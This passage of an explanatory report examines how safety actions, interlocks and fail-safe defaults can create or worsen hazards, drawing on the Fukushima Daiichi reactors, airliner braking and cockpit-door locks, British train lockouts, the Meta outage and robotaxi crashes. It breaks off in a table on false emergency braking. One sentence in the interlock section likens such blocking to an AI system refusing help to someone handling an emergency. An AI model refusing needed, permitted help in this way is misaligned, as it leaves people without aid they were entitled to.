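The correct answer is 0.0025. Setting the valve's success to 1 makes the risk about 5 per cent too high, even with the full formula. Using the complete list of prime implicants in the last row also makes it about 5 per cent too high unless the analyst uses the full formula, because {L, R, I} overlaps with the other two combinations and the shortcuts count most or all of the overlap twice. A binary decision diagram avoids this double counting.

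The errors can be much larger when failures are common. In a small model by Knudsen and colleagues, every part fails 30 per cent of the time. On one path, the delete-term method leaves a single combination of three failed parts, with a probability of 0.027. The path also requires three other parts to work, so the true probability is 0.0093. Over the whole tree, the method gives 0.944 accidents a year instead of 0.71.

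They then tested a detailed model of a nuclear plant. Accounting for the successes lowered the estimated frequency of core damage by about 1 per cent for losses of outside power and by 23 per cent for earthquakes. Almost all of the earthquake reduction came from one of the model's six earthquake strengths, for which the estimate fell by two-thirds. For the two higher strengths, it fell by less than 2 per cent. High failure probabilities therefore make a large error possible, but the size of the error also depends on how much of the risk lies on paths that include a success.

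These shortcuts all overstate the risk, which many analysts accept as a safety margin. But Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, describe a common simplification that understates it, in which programs save computing time by discarding combinations whose probability falls below a cutoff. If a program keeps a thousand combinations with a probability of one in a billion each and drops a million that are a hundred times less likely, it drops ten times as much risk as it keeps. Epstein and Rauzy used binary decision diagrams to solve all 181 paths of a large nuclear event tree exactly, and found that the standard method gave "wrong results in a significant proportion of cases", though they caution against drawing firm conclusions from one model.

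For a plant whose parts rarely fail, an error of a few per cent in the total is smaller than the uncertainty in the failure rates. The shortcuts mislead more when an action's success creates the danger, because they hide the harm that a more reliable action can do, as they did for the isolation valve. Better arithmetic doesn't help if the analyst has marked the success branch "safe" without considering what the action changed.

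### Lowering the pressure in a reactor

A nuclear reactor needs cooling water long after it shuts down, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel. A boiling water reactor normally operates at about 7 megapascals (MPa), or 70 times atmospheric pressure, and only powerful pumps can push water in at that pressure. If those pumps fail, operators can lower the pressure by opening relief valves that send steam into a pool of water in the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Once the pressure is low enough, even a fire engine can inject water.

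Lowering the pressure also uses up water. Steam leaves through the valves, and the falling pressure makes some of the remaining water boil at once. If no new water arrives soon, the fuel is uncovered earlier than it would have been at high pressure.

Let j be the probability that injection fails after the operators lower the pressure, and assume that the core is then damaged. Let c be the probability of core damage if the pressure stays high. These correspond to a and b in the earlier comparison of acting with not acting, so lowering the pressure helps only while j is below c. If the relief valves fail to open with probability d, the event tree gives

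risk of core damage = d·c + (1 − d)·j.

With c = 0.95, j = 0.2 and d = 0.05, the risk is 0.0475 + 0.19, or about 24 per cent. Four-fifths of that comes from the path on which the valves open as intended. The valves are still worth having, because the risk without them would be 95 per cent.

Both probabilities change during an accident. While a high-pressure pump is running, c is low and there is little reason to open the valves. When that pump stops, c rises quickly. The value of j depends on factors such as whether a low-pressure pump is connected and has fuel and water.

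### Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut the power to Unit 2 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. A pump driven by steam from the reactor kept cooling the core for almost three days, although the operators could neither monitor nor control it. The pump had stopped by about 13:30 on 14 March.

The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) and the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) describe what happened next.

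| | National Research Council | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Relief valve opens | 17:45 | 18:02, after failed attempts from 16:34 |
| Pressure before | 7.8 MPa | about 7 MPa |
| Pressure after | 0.7 MPa within 45 minutes | about 0.65 MPa at 19:03 |
| Water injection | possible from about 19:00 | begins at 19:54 |

The accounts differ by 17 minutes on when the valve opened, but they agree that the pressure fell and the reactor lost much of its water before any new water went in. According to the IAEA, injection could have started as soon as the pressure was low enough, but the fire engine chosen to pump the water had run out of fuel. The reactor therefore spent about 50 minutes at low pressure with no water going in.

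The National Research Council also writes that workers did not connect fire trucks to Unit 2 until after 23:00. This seems to conflict with its own statement that injection became possible around 19:00, and with the IAEA's finding that workers had completed a line with two fire engines by 14:43. The IAEA's account is more detailed on this point and probably more reliable.

The supply was still unsteady after 19:54 because the fire engines could pump against at most about 1 MPa. The reactor's pressure passed that level at 21:00 and reached 1.9 MPa at 22:50, so operators had to keep opening valves. At 21:55, instruments showed that radiation in the main part of the containment had risen 5,000-fold since the afternoon, a sign of serious damage to the core.

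Opening the valves sped up the loss of water, but it probably didn't turn a survivable situation into a meltdown. Staff had estimated that the water would fall to the top of the fuel at around 17:30, before the valve opened on either timeline. The fire engines could not have injected any water at 7 MPa, so c was close to 1. The case shows how a successful action can open a path to core damage, but is weak evidence that leaving the valves shut would have been better.

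#### What else the operators could have done

The main alternative was to wait until workers had opened a route for venting gas from the containment. At 12:30 the pool meant to condense the steam was already at 149°C, close to boiling at its pressure. Staff feared that more steam would overload the containment, so they delayed opening the relief valves. By 16:00 there was still no vent route, and the president of TEPCO, the plant's owner, ordered the site superintendent not to wait any longer.

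Waiting would almost certainly have been worse for the core, because nobody ever managed to vent Unit 2. But the concern about the containment was reasonable. Containment pressure did not rise noticeably during the initial steam release, but it exceeded the design limit later that evening, and radioactive material probably leaked out.

A better opportunity may have come a day earlier, on 13 March. Workers had lined up a vent route, connected car batteries to the relief-valve controls and laid hoses for seawater. The steam-driven pump was still running, so the reactor had more water to lose. But lowering the pressure would have cut off the pump's steam, and the seawater injection meant to replace it was far from secure. Units 1 and 3 needed the same seawater, and the pit that supplied it ran so low overnight that injection stopped. At 11:01 on 14 March, an explosion at Unit 3 damaged hoses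 and fire engines, and the vent valve at Unit 2 closed.

Unit 3 had already shown the danger of switching too early. At 02:45 on 13 March, its operators shut down a high-pressure pump they no longer trusted, intending to open the relief valves and inject water with a weaker pump. They could not open the valves or restart the high-pressure pump, and the core went without cooling for more than six hours. The National Research Council doubts that the plan would have worked even if the valves had opened, because the weaker pump could deliver at most 0.6 MPa.

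Operators at Unit 3 shut down a working pump before its replacement was ready, while those at Unit 2 kept using theirs until it stopped. Keeping a working pump running while preparing its replacement was the sounder choice, but once the Unit 2 pump stopped, there was little time to recover from another failure. An empty fuel tank then left the reactor without water for most of an hour.

### Containment sprays and hydrogen

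Cooling the containment involves a similar trade-off. When nuclear fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam and produces hydrogen. Steam and hydrogen then escape from the reactor and raise the pressure in the containment. To keep the containment from bursting, some reactors have water sprays under its roof. These sprays have more than 500 nozzles, according to Malet, Foissac and colleagues. The drops cool the gas and condense the steam.

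But steam also keeps hydrogen from burning. As a rough guide, a mixture of air and hydrogen can't burn if more than about 55 to 60 per cent of the gas is steam. Suppose the containment holds 35 parts of air, 60 of steam and 5 of hydrogen. If the spray condenses 50 parts of steam, only half the gas is left and the pressure falls by at least half. Hydrogen rises from 5 to 10 per cent of the gas, and steam falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The lower pressure puts less strain on the containment, but a spark could now ignite the gas. The IAEA lists such burning among the threats to a containment's integrity.

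In the ERCOSAM tests, researchers built up layers of gas in large vessels and then turned on a spray or a cooler. Both lowered the pressure, but the spray did so faster and changed the distribution of the gases far more, according to a summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research results. This can be useful, because falling drops stir the gas and can break up a layer rich in hydrogen. A spray can therefore remove the most dangerous pocket of gas while making the average mixture more flammable.

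Spraying is safer if a hydrogen burn afterwards is less likely to break the containment than the steam pressure would be without the spray. When the pressure is close to the design limit, spraying is usually the better choice. With more margin, it may be safer to wait while recombiners, catalytic devices that turn hydrogen and oxygen into water without a flame, remove some of the hydrogen. The choice is especially difficult after a long power cut, because the containment may already be full of steam and hydrogen by the time the sprays can run.

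### Weighing the next danger in advance

Operators can't work through such comparisons for the first time during an accident, so experts have tried to make some of them beforehand. *Impact of Short-Term Severe Accident Management Actions in a Long-Term Perspective* (Gustavsson, Rohde and Vidard, 2000), a technical note for the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, examines how actions in roughly the first 24 hours can make an accident easier or harder to manage later. It includes hydrogen and containment sprays among the issues to consider.

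If molten fuel breaks through the reactor vessel, water in the cavity below can cool it and trap radioactive material, but molten fuel falling into water can also cause a steam explosion. Gustavsson and colleagues recommend flooding the cavity early, once the core has started to melt, and judge that for some types of containment the benefits far outweigh the risk of an explosion. They advise against waiting because operators can't easily tell when the vessel will fail once melting has begun, and because experiments suggest that molten fuel cools better if it falls into water than if water covers it afterwards.

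For other actions, they recommend the action together with a precaution against its side effect:

- Refilling the steam generators, which carry heat away from a pressurised water reactor, helps to cool it. But if a tube inside has broken, water without neutron-absorbing boron may flow back into the reactor, so operators should monitor the pressure difference between the two sides.
- Active cooling keeps the pressure in the containment down, but existing systems pump contaminated water outside it. Operators should be ready to isolate a leaking circuit and start another. A Swedish study found that one reactor would need active cooling for a year after a severe accident and another for five years.

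Gustavsson and colleagues leave it to the companies that run the plants to write specific instructions. A general rule for when to use the sprays would be hard to write in any case, because it depends on how much pressure the containment can bear, how much hydrogen the core has produced and whether the recombiners are removing it fast enough.

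## Interlocks and fail-safe logic that block recovery

The designers of an interlock decide in advance when an action is too risky, and the equipment then prevents that action whatever the operators think at the time. This can block recovery from an emergency, which often requires actions that would be dangerous during normal operation.

### Permissives, lockouts and defaults

A permissive is a condition that must hold before equipment allows an action. An airliner's reverse thrust, for example, requires evidence that the aircraft is on the ground. A lockout keeps equipment off after a fault until someone with the right tools or authority resets it. A fail-safe default determines what equipment does when it loses power or a signal.

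All of these prevent some actions that people would take wrongly, and sometimes refuse one that people need. Let q be the probability that the danger is really present when an interlock blocks an action, H the harm if the action then goes ahead, and N the harm of refusing the action when the danger is absent. Blocking is the better policy if

q·H > (1 − q)·N.

If H is 100 times N, the interlock is worth having as long as at least about one block in 100 is justified. Most interlocks easily pass this test.

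The weak point is the estimate of how much harm the interlock does by blocking an action, because that harm changes with circumstances. Blocking one pump from starting does little harm while three others are running, but may lead to the loss of the whole plant if it is the last pump available. If one event both triggers the interlock and disables the alternatives, the harm from blocking is greatest just when the interlock acts. The same can be true when an AI system refuses to help someone handling an emergency.

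### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi plant had two isolation condensers, trains A and B, which could cool the reactor without a pump. In each one, steam from the reactor flowed through tubes in a tank of water, condensed, and ran back to the reactor by gravity. This required no electricity as long as the valves were open and the tank held water. The system could run for about eight hours without outside power or extra water, according to the Science Council of Japan working group report *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2017).

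The pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so a break in one could drain the reactor into the surrounding building. To prevent this, each train had four isolation valves. The steam pipe and the return pipe each had one valve inside the containment and one outside. Sensors at a bend in each pipe measured the difference in pressure between the inside and outside of the curve, which indicates flow speed. If the flow was fast enough to indicate a break, a control circuit signaled all four valves to close.

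The designers also had to choose what would happen if the detection circuit lost power. An unpowered circuit can't signal a break, so they took the cautious option and made a loss of power trigger the same order as a break.

Closing the condenser by default was reasonable when other cooling systems were available, because it would then do little harm. But the high-pressure pump that could have replaced the condenser also needed battery power to start, so a failure that cut off the detection circuit was likely to disable the pump too. The owner, TEPCO, told the Science Council's working group that it had never considered losing all power, including batteries, and had no manuals or training for it.

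Suppose a pipe is broken in one of every 10,000 losses of control power. Closing the valves is then the better default only if a break that nobody can isolate is at least about 10,000 times as harmful as losing the condenser. That may be true when other systems can take over, because losing the condenser then does almost no harm. It can't be true when no other system is left, because the core then melts without the condenser too. An earthquake makes a break more likely, but even if a pipe were broken in one of every 100 losses of power, the break would still have to be about 100 times as harmful as losing the condenser.

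### How the flood closed the valves

After the earthquake on 11 March 2011, both trains started automatically at 14:52 and cooled the reactor faster than the operating manual's limit of 55°C an hour, which protects the reactor from thermal stress. Operators therefore shut down both trains at 15:03, then ran train A in bursts of about two minutes by opening and closing valve 3A on its return pipe. They last closed the valve at 15:34, about three minutes before the tsunami flooded the electrical rooms.

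How the valves responded depended on the order in which the circuits failed. The inner valves had motors powered by alternating current, and the outer valves had motors powered by direct current from the batteries. A valve takes 20 to 30 seconds to close, and it stops wherever it is if its motor loses power. If the detection circuit failed first, the closing order went out while the motors could still carry it out. If the motors failed first, the valves stayed open. If everything had failed at once, every valve would have stayed in place. A prime implicant for this way of losing the condenser thus includes a detection circuit without power and a valve motor that still has it.

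Japan's parliamentary investigation, the Diet commission, rejected this sequence because AC power charges the batteries, so DC power should last at least as long as AC. The Nuclear Regulation Authority, Japan's regulator, disagreed in its *Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014). Water can disable a DC panel while the AC supply is still running. The cabinet supplying the detection circuit was in a basement that flooded, and the cabinet supplying the circuit that sends the closing order was on the floor above, in a room where inspectors found no trace of water.

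The table gives the regulator's conclusions about each valve after the flood.

| Valve | Position | Motor power | Train A | Train B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, steam pipe | inside containment | AC | unclear | probably open |
| 2, steam pipe | outside | DC | closed | closed |
| 3, return pipe | outside | DC | already closed by operators | already closed by operators |
| 4, return pipe | inside containment | AC | unclear | probably open |

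The inner valves mattered most because nobody could reach them. Once shut, they could reopen only with AC power, and Unit 1 had none.

### Three hours without an answer

The flood also cut power to the control room's lights and instruments, so the operators couldn't see the position of any valve. At first they assumed the condenser was working. They sent people to check, but poor access and radiation kept them from reaching the valves.

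At about 18:00 some DC power returned, and indicator lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. The operators had closed 3A themselves, but 2A normally stays open. They suspected that the logic had closed all four valves, and at 18:18 they opened 2A and 3A, the outer two, in case the inner two had not shut completely. They heard steam and saw a plume, which soon stopped. At 18:25 they closed 3A again. TEPCO later explained that when the steam stopped, the operators thought the isolation signal might have closed the inner valves. By about 18:30, almost three hours after the flood, they were convinced the condenser was not cooling the reactor.

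The plant's emergency centre did not reach the same conclusion until 23:50. The National Research Council reports that the operators had told the centre about the steam but not that they had closed the valve again. At 21:19 a gauge showed, probably wrongly, that the water was above the fuel. The operators also asked for batteries to open the relief valves so that a low-pressure pump could inject water, but the centre did not act on the request for several hours. TEPCO estimates that the water fell to the top of the fuel at about 18:10 and that core damage began at about 18:50, some 20 minutes after the operators understood the problem and five hours before the centre did.

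Training had not prepared staff to recognise a working condenser. In routine tests, they opened and closed the valves one at a time to keep steam from flowing, so they never saw the condenser cool a reactor or produce a plume from the building's exhaust outlet.

### What remains uncertain about the valves

Nobody knows how far valves 1A and 4A closed. The National Research Council thinks they probably closed most of the way, which would mean the detection circuit lost power before the motors did. The regulator left the question open because it could not establish exactly when each supply failed.

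The water level in train A's tank is the best physical evidence of how much heat the condenser removed. The tank is normally 80 per cent full, and TEPCO found it 65 per cent full in October 2011. Some steam must therefore have reached the condenser and boiled off water, but the level also shows that the condenser removed only a limited amount of heat.

The Diet commission argued instead that the steam stopped because hydrogen from the overheated fuel had blocked the narrow tubes, since hydrogen does not condense as steam does. Nuclear Engineering International reports that TEPCO, in its own study, partly blamed the valves and accepted that hydrogen might have contributed. But if TEPCO's estimate for the start of core damage is right, little hydrogen would have formed by 18:25. Hydrogen is a better explanation for poor cooling later that night, after the operators reopened 3A at 21:30.

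TEPCO argued in 2015 that the condenser could have continued cooling if the operators had not closed valve 3A at 18:25. The government's investigation committee thought that the inner valves were too nearly closed for the condenser to work. Only an inspection inside Unit 1's containment can settle how far those valves closed, and TEPCO was still surveying it in 2026.

Train B may have been the larger missed opportunity. If its inner valves were open, as the regulator thinks likely, the only closed valves were the two outside the containment, which ran on DC power. The Science Council's report suggests that a portable battery might have been enough to open them. The operators could not have known this, because the positions of the inner valves depended on which cabinet the water had reached first.

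### Unit 2 and the case for failing in place

Unit 2 had a steam-driven pump instead of a condenser. When the power failed, the pump's isolation valves stayed open, and it ran for almost three days before failing. Its failure led operators to lower the reactor's pressure.

The official accounts disagree about why Unit 1's valves closed and Unit 2's did not. The Science Council of Japan says the designs differed. Unit 1's valves were "fail-safe" and closed, while Unit 2's were "fail-as-is" and stayed where they were. According to the National Research Council, Unit 2 had closing logic too, but the flood apparently cut power to the valve motors before the logic could act. The second account is more specific about the circuit and probably more reliable. If it is right, Unit 2 kept its cooling because of the order in which its electrical equipment happened to fail.

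The timing was also lucky. Unit 2's pump had stopped automatically at 15:28 because the reactor had enough water. Operators restarted it at 15:39, and the last power failed at 15:41. If the power had failed just before the restart, the valves would have stayed in place and the pump would have remained off.

At Unit 1, by contrast, valve 3A was already closed when the flood came, so a fail-as-is design would have kept the condenser off until someone opened the valve. With the inner valves left fully open, the operators' attempt to do so at 18:18 might have restored full cooling about half an hour before the estimated start of core damage. The design would thus have given them a real chance to save the core that evening. The Science Council's report says that it could have delayed the meltdown by about eight hours, but it would not have provided eight more hours of automatic cooling.

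A delay could have helped the other reactors too. At 15:30 on 12 March, workers restored a low-voltage supply to Unit 2, but six minutes later hydrogen exploded in Unit 1's building and the supply failed. The Science Council's report says the meltdowns in Units 2 and 3 might have been avoidable without this explosion. It does not claim that a working condenser would certainly have prevented the explosion.

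The site's managers at first thought Unit 2 was in more trouble than Unit 1, because they could not confirm that Unit 2's pump was running. They concentrated on Unit 2 while Unit 1's core was overheating. They did not realise that Unit 2's pump must be working until about 22:00, when workers read the water level by hand and found it 3.4 metres above the fuel.

### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 landed in heavy rain at Warsaw and could not brake for about nine seconds because its systems did not register a landing. Two of the 70 people aboard died. The A320's ground spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway, deployed only if each main landing gear carried a load of about 6.3 tonnes or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required that load on both gears. The pilots could not override these conditions.

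These permissives guard against fatal accidents. In 1970 a pilot of an Air Canada DC-8 deployed the spoilers just before touchdown at Toronto, and all 109 people aboard died. In 1991 a thrust reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok, and the crash killed all 223 people aboard.

At Warsaw the crew expected a crosswind and sudden changes in wind, so they flew faster than usual and landed with the right wing low. The right wheels touched down about 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway and slid on water without spinning up. The spoilers and reversers could not deploy until the left wheels touched down at about 1,525 metres. The aircraft left the runway at about 72 knots and hit an embankment.

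The wait used up about 750 metres. At its average deceleration over the rest of the runway, the aircraft would have needed roughly another 350 metres to stop. It might have stopped in time if the spoilers and reversers had worked from the first touch, though braking on only one set of wheels would have been weaker. Poland's accident investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions in the changing wind, and named the aircraft's braking conditions as a contributing factor. A slower approach or a second attempt would also have avoided the accident.

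### Germanwings 9525

After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that people in the cabin could not force open. On the A320, crew outside the cockpit can enter an emergency code if they think both pilots are unconscious. If nobody in the cockpit responds, the door unlocks for a few seconds. But a pilot can cancel the request with a switch that also disables the keypad for five minutes, so that a hijacker can't get in by forcing a crew member to give up the code.

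On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit, and the co-pilot set the aircraft to descend into the French Alps. The captain asked to come in and then tried to break down the door. The aircraft crashed after descending for about ten minutes, killing all 150 people aboard. France's accident investigators, the BEA, found that the security requirements for the door had made it impossible to enter the cockpit in time.

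The cockpit door lock can distinguish an unconscious crew from one that refuses entry, but not a pilot who is resisting a hijacker from one who is crashing the aircraft. Shortening the lockout would not help, because a pilot who is awake can renew it and a hijacker could wait for it to end. The danger was already known, because in 2013 the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out the co-pilot and crashed, killing 33 people.

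The BEA recommended changes to medical monitoring and support for pilots, but none to the door. Many airlines began requiring two people in the cockpit at all times, though some later dropped the rule. The rule keeps someone inside who can open the door, but it also means more people enter the cockpit during a flight, which the door was meant to limit. Nobody can say how many hijackings the doors have prevented, because airport screening and passenger behaviour changed at the same time.

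### Lockouts across a whole fleet

When lightning and the loss of two large generators disturbed the British grid on 9 August 2019, its frequency fell from 50 to 48.8 Hz and returned to normal in about five minutes. According to the technical report by National Grid ESO, then the grid operator, about 60 trains north and south of London shut down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz. Drivers could restart some of them, but on others the protection systems had locked out, and a technician had to come to restart the train. Railway staff evacuated passengers from 23 trains.

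A lockout of this kind protects a train's electrical equipment from restarting onto a fault that could damage it. It causes little disruption if only one train in the fleet needs a technician's visit. If five technicians each need half an hour per train, including travel, one stranded train is running again in half an hour, but the last of 30 waits three hours. In practice the wait is longer, because the technicians have to travel on the same blocked network. A single grid disturbance caused all 60 lockouts, but the lockout logic handled each one as a separate fault.

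Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours on 4 October 2021. Santosh Janardhan, who ran infrastructure at the company now called Meta, explained in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) that a command issued during routine maintenance had accidentally disconnected the network linking the company's data centres. An auditing tool should have stopped the command but had a bug.

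A working safety check then made the outage worse. Meta had groups of servers that translate website names into numerical addresses, and each group advertised a route to itself. If a group could not reach the data centres, it withdrew its route so that users would go to a healthier one. This rule works well when one group has a problem, but on 4 October all the groups lost contact together and withdrew their routes, which made the servers unreachable although they were still running.

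Keeping the routes open would not have restored the apps, because the data centres were cut off anyway. But losing the address servers also broke many internal tools that engineers would have used to investigate. Staff had to go to the data centres, where security against intruders slowed them down at the doors and on the routers. Janardhan judged that better protection every day was worth a slower repair after a rare failure. This is reasonable for a social network, but harder to defend for a service that people rely on to call for help.

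### What each remedy lets back in

An **override** lets the operator bypass an interlock, including by mistake. Suppose that one landing in 10 million needs an override for reverse thrust, and that having one saves two lives each time. Over 100 million flights, it would save 20 lives. If a pilot misused it in the air once in those flights and 150 people died, it would cause far more deaths than it prevented. Airbus instead reduced the landing-gear load needed to deploy the spoilers, so they can deploy after a lighter touchdown, including one from which the aircraft might bounce.

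Overrides are easier to justify when the interlock protects only a machine. Steam-driven pumps like the one at Fukushima's Unit 2 have a trip that stops them if containment pressure is too high. After the accident, operators of similar reactors began rewriting their emergency procedures to override this trip, although doing so could break the pump.

A time limit lets a lockout expire without a specialist. Siemens, which built the British trains, began work on software that would let drivers recover them. Automatic restarts after a few minutes would be faster, but a train with a real electrical fault would then restart with the fault still present. Allowing only two or three attempts limits the damage. Designers can also delay the interlock so that a brief loss of signal doesn't count as a fault. At Fukushima, a delay would have helped only if the valve motors lost power before it ended, and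 in a real pipe break it would have let steam escape for slightly longer.

With **failing in place**, losing a signal does not trigger an action. The condenser's logic would have treated "no information" differently from "broken pipe". The original hazard returns if the same earthquake breaks the pipe and cuts the detector's power, since reactor steam could then escape outside the containment with nothing to stop it. Failing in place also leaves equipment in whatever state it was already in, as the closed valve 3A shows. It suits systems that run continuously better than ones that operators keep switching on and off.

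**Physical access** gives people a last resort when the controls stop working. Moving the condenser's inner valves outside the containment would have put them within reach, at least until radiation rose, but no valve could then have isolated a break between the containment wall and the first valve. Easier access for staff can also let intruders in. At Unit 2, crews who had to set valves by hand on the night of the tsunami lost time because they did not know where the valves were and lacked keys to locked doors. They finished late that evening, before contamination made long visits to the building impossible. Plants can keep the locks and avoid much of that delay by storing keys, maps and batteries where the night shift can find them.

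## Automated vehicles whose safe stop or emergency braking created a hazard

A driverless car needs a default response to trouble because nobody inside can take over when a sensor fails or another car hits it. The car may stop where it is or pull over first. The standards body SAE calls the result a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that the name overstates the definition, which doesn't require the remaining risk to be the lowest possible.

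A stationary car is usually safe at the kerb of a quiet street, but in a fast lane another vehicle may run into it, and at a junction it may hold up an ambulance. Pulling over avoids both problems, but the car then has to move just after something has gone wrong, when its software may be detecting its surroundings poorly. In San Francisco, a robotaxi moved in 2023 when it should have stayed where it was, and another company's robotaxis failed to move in 2025 when they should have.

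### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate the crash. Koopman, who teaches computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their timelines. An empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a pedestrian began crossing on the far side of the junction against the signal.

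| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | The pedestrian leaves the Cruise car's lane, and soon stops in the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
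| 0 | The Cruise car hits the pedestrian | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over the pedestrian | braking |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It begins to pull over, dragging the pedestrian | up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Exponent concluded that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking as soon as she entered its lane. Stopping from 18.4 mph at a hard 0.8 g takes about 14 feet, which leaves roughly a quarter of a second to react. That is enough time for a computer but not for a human driver. Koopman adds that the software had been tracking both the pedestrian and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them.

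The second movement was a separate mistake. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision, including the location and apparent severity of the impact. It wrongly classed this one as a side impact, which called for pulling over. The pedestrian was so close that the car's body hid much of her from its laser sensors, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. Cruise also found an error in its map. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to pull over.

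Collision detection failed, but the pullover function worked as designed. In fault-tree terms, the dragging required a person under the car, a misclassified collision and a working pullover function. If the pullover function had been broken, the car would have stayed where it was. Another protective function then limited the harm. The trapped pedestrian caused a front wheel to spin, and the software detected that the car was not moving properly and brought it to a gradual stop. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

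Exponent reported no hardware or software failure, which is true only in the sense that every part worked as specified. Koopman argues that the specification itself was unsafe. The software braked for an unidentified object in case it was a person, but started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that vehicles wait briefly for remote staff after any collision, and suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis stranded in traffic had led Cruise to favour clearing the lane quickly.

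How long a car should wait depends on the road. Let k be the chance that a collision has left someone trapped, and u the chance per minute that another vehicle hits the stopped car. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and remote staff would always notice a trapped person, waiting t minutes is safer than moving at once as long as

u·t < k.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that k is 1 in 1,000. On a slow street where u is 1 in 10,000 per minute, the car can wait up to ten minutes. On a motorway where u is 1 in 100 per minute, it can wait only six seconds, barely longer than Cruise's staff took to connect. A city street with a 25 mph limit is much closer to the slow street than to the motorway.

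Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said the update would have kept the car stationary after the collision. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told regulators about the dragging. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), which closed the federal investigation, records that Cruise no longer operates.

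After a collision with a pedestrian, pulling over is almost always worse than staying still. It is unclear whether Cruise's pullovers raised risk overall, because moving out of traffic after a minor bump probably prevents some second crashes, and neither Cruise nor NHTSA gives a figure for them. The dangerous situation was also rare. NHTSA found five collisions between Cruise cars and pedestrians, three of them with injuries, so engineers had very few real cases to check the classification against. Most of the evidence comes from investigators Cruise paid, and Koopman advises readers to assume it shows the company in the best possible light.

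### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that up to 130,000 customers lost electricity and that robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo stood in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car first sends a request for remote confirmation, a precaution Waymo introduced early in its deployment. The outage caused a surge of these requests that created a backlog, and cars waited in the road for answers.

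The confirmation works like an interlock that a person has to release, so it depends on how fast people can answer. If ten staff each take 30 seconds per request, together they can handle 20 a minute. If 26 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by six a minute. After 15 minutes, 90 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait four and a half minutes. At 19 requests a minute, there would be hardly any backlog. A procedure can therefore cope well with small outages, as Waymo says this one had, and fall behind in a slightly larger one. A single event triggered all the requests, just as one grid disturbance locked out 60 British trains in 2019.

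According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately is badly suited to working out that order.

Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the number of dark traffic signals but accepts that its cars' delays added to congestion on some streets. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that hundreds of police and fire crews were directing traffic by hand. The city's Department of Emergency Management advised residents to stay at home. Waymo paused its service as officials urged people to keep the roads clear for emergency services. It had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to depots in waves. Service resumed on Sunday evening.

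The company's main change is to give the cars information about regional outages, so that they cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This makes sense because confirming that a signal is dark is least useful in a large outage. On an ordinary day, a signal that looks dark may be a working red light hidden by glare, and confirmation could prevent a serious crash. When a whole district has no power, almost every signal that looks dark really is dark, so confirmation prevents few mistakes, and each minute of waiting does more harm because the streets are already jammed. But with fewer confirmations, the software must handle more of the remaining cases alone, such as a junction where a police officer is waving traffic through.

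The confirmation rule made things worse in one unusual situation, and there is no good reason to think it raised risk overall. The known harm was delay. Waymo mentions no collision in its account, but it also doesn't say how many cars stopped, how long they waited or whether any held up a fire engine. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could also cut the communications that remote staff rely on, and more people would need ambulances.

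### Emergency braking with nothing ahead

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is far more common than driverless cars. It monitors the road ahead and brakes if a collision is imminent and the driver does not react. Sometimes it trips spuriously, braking when no collision is imminent. The usual danger is that the vehicle behind hits the braking car.

NHTSA has investigated such complaints for years. Claims Journal (2019) reported that more than 840 Nissan Rogue drivers had complained of false braking, and that the agency had reports of 14 crashes and five injuries. The table shows three later investigations that NHTSA upgraded to engineering analyses, the stage it must complete before it can demand a recall.

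| Vehicles | Upgraded | Number on the road | Reports | Alleging a crash | Alleging an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | April 2024 | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 |
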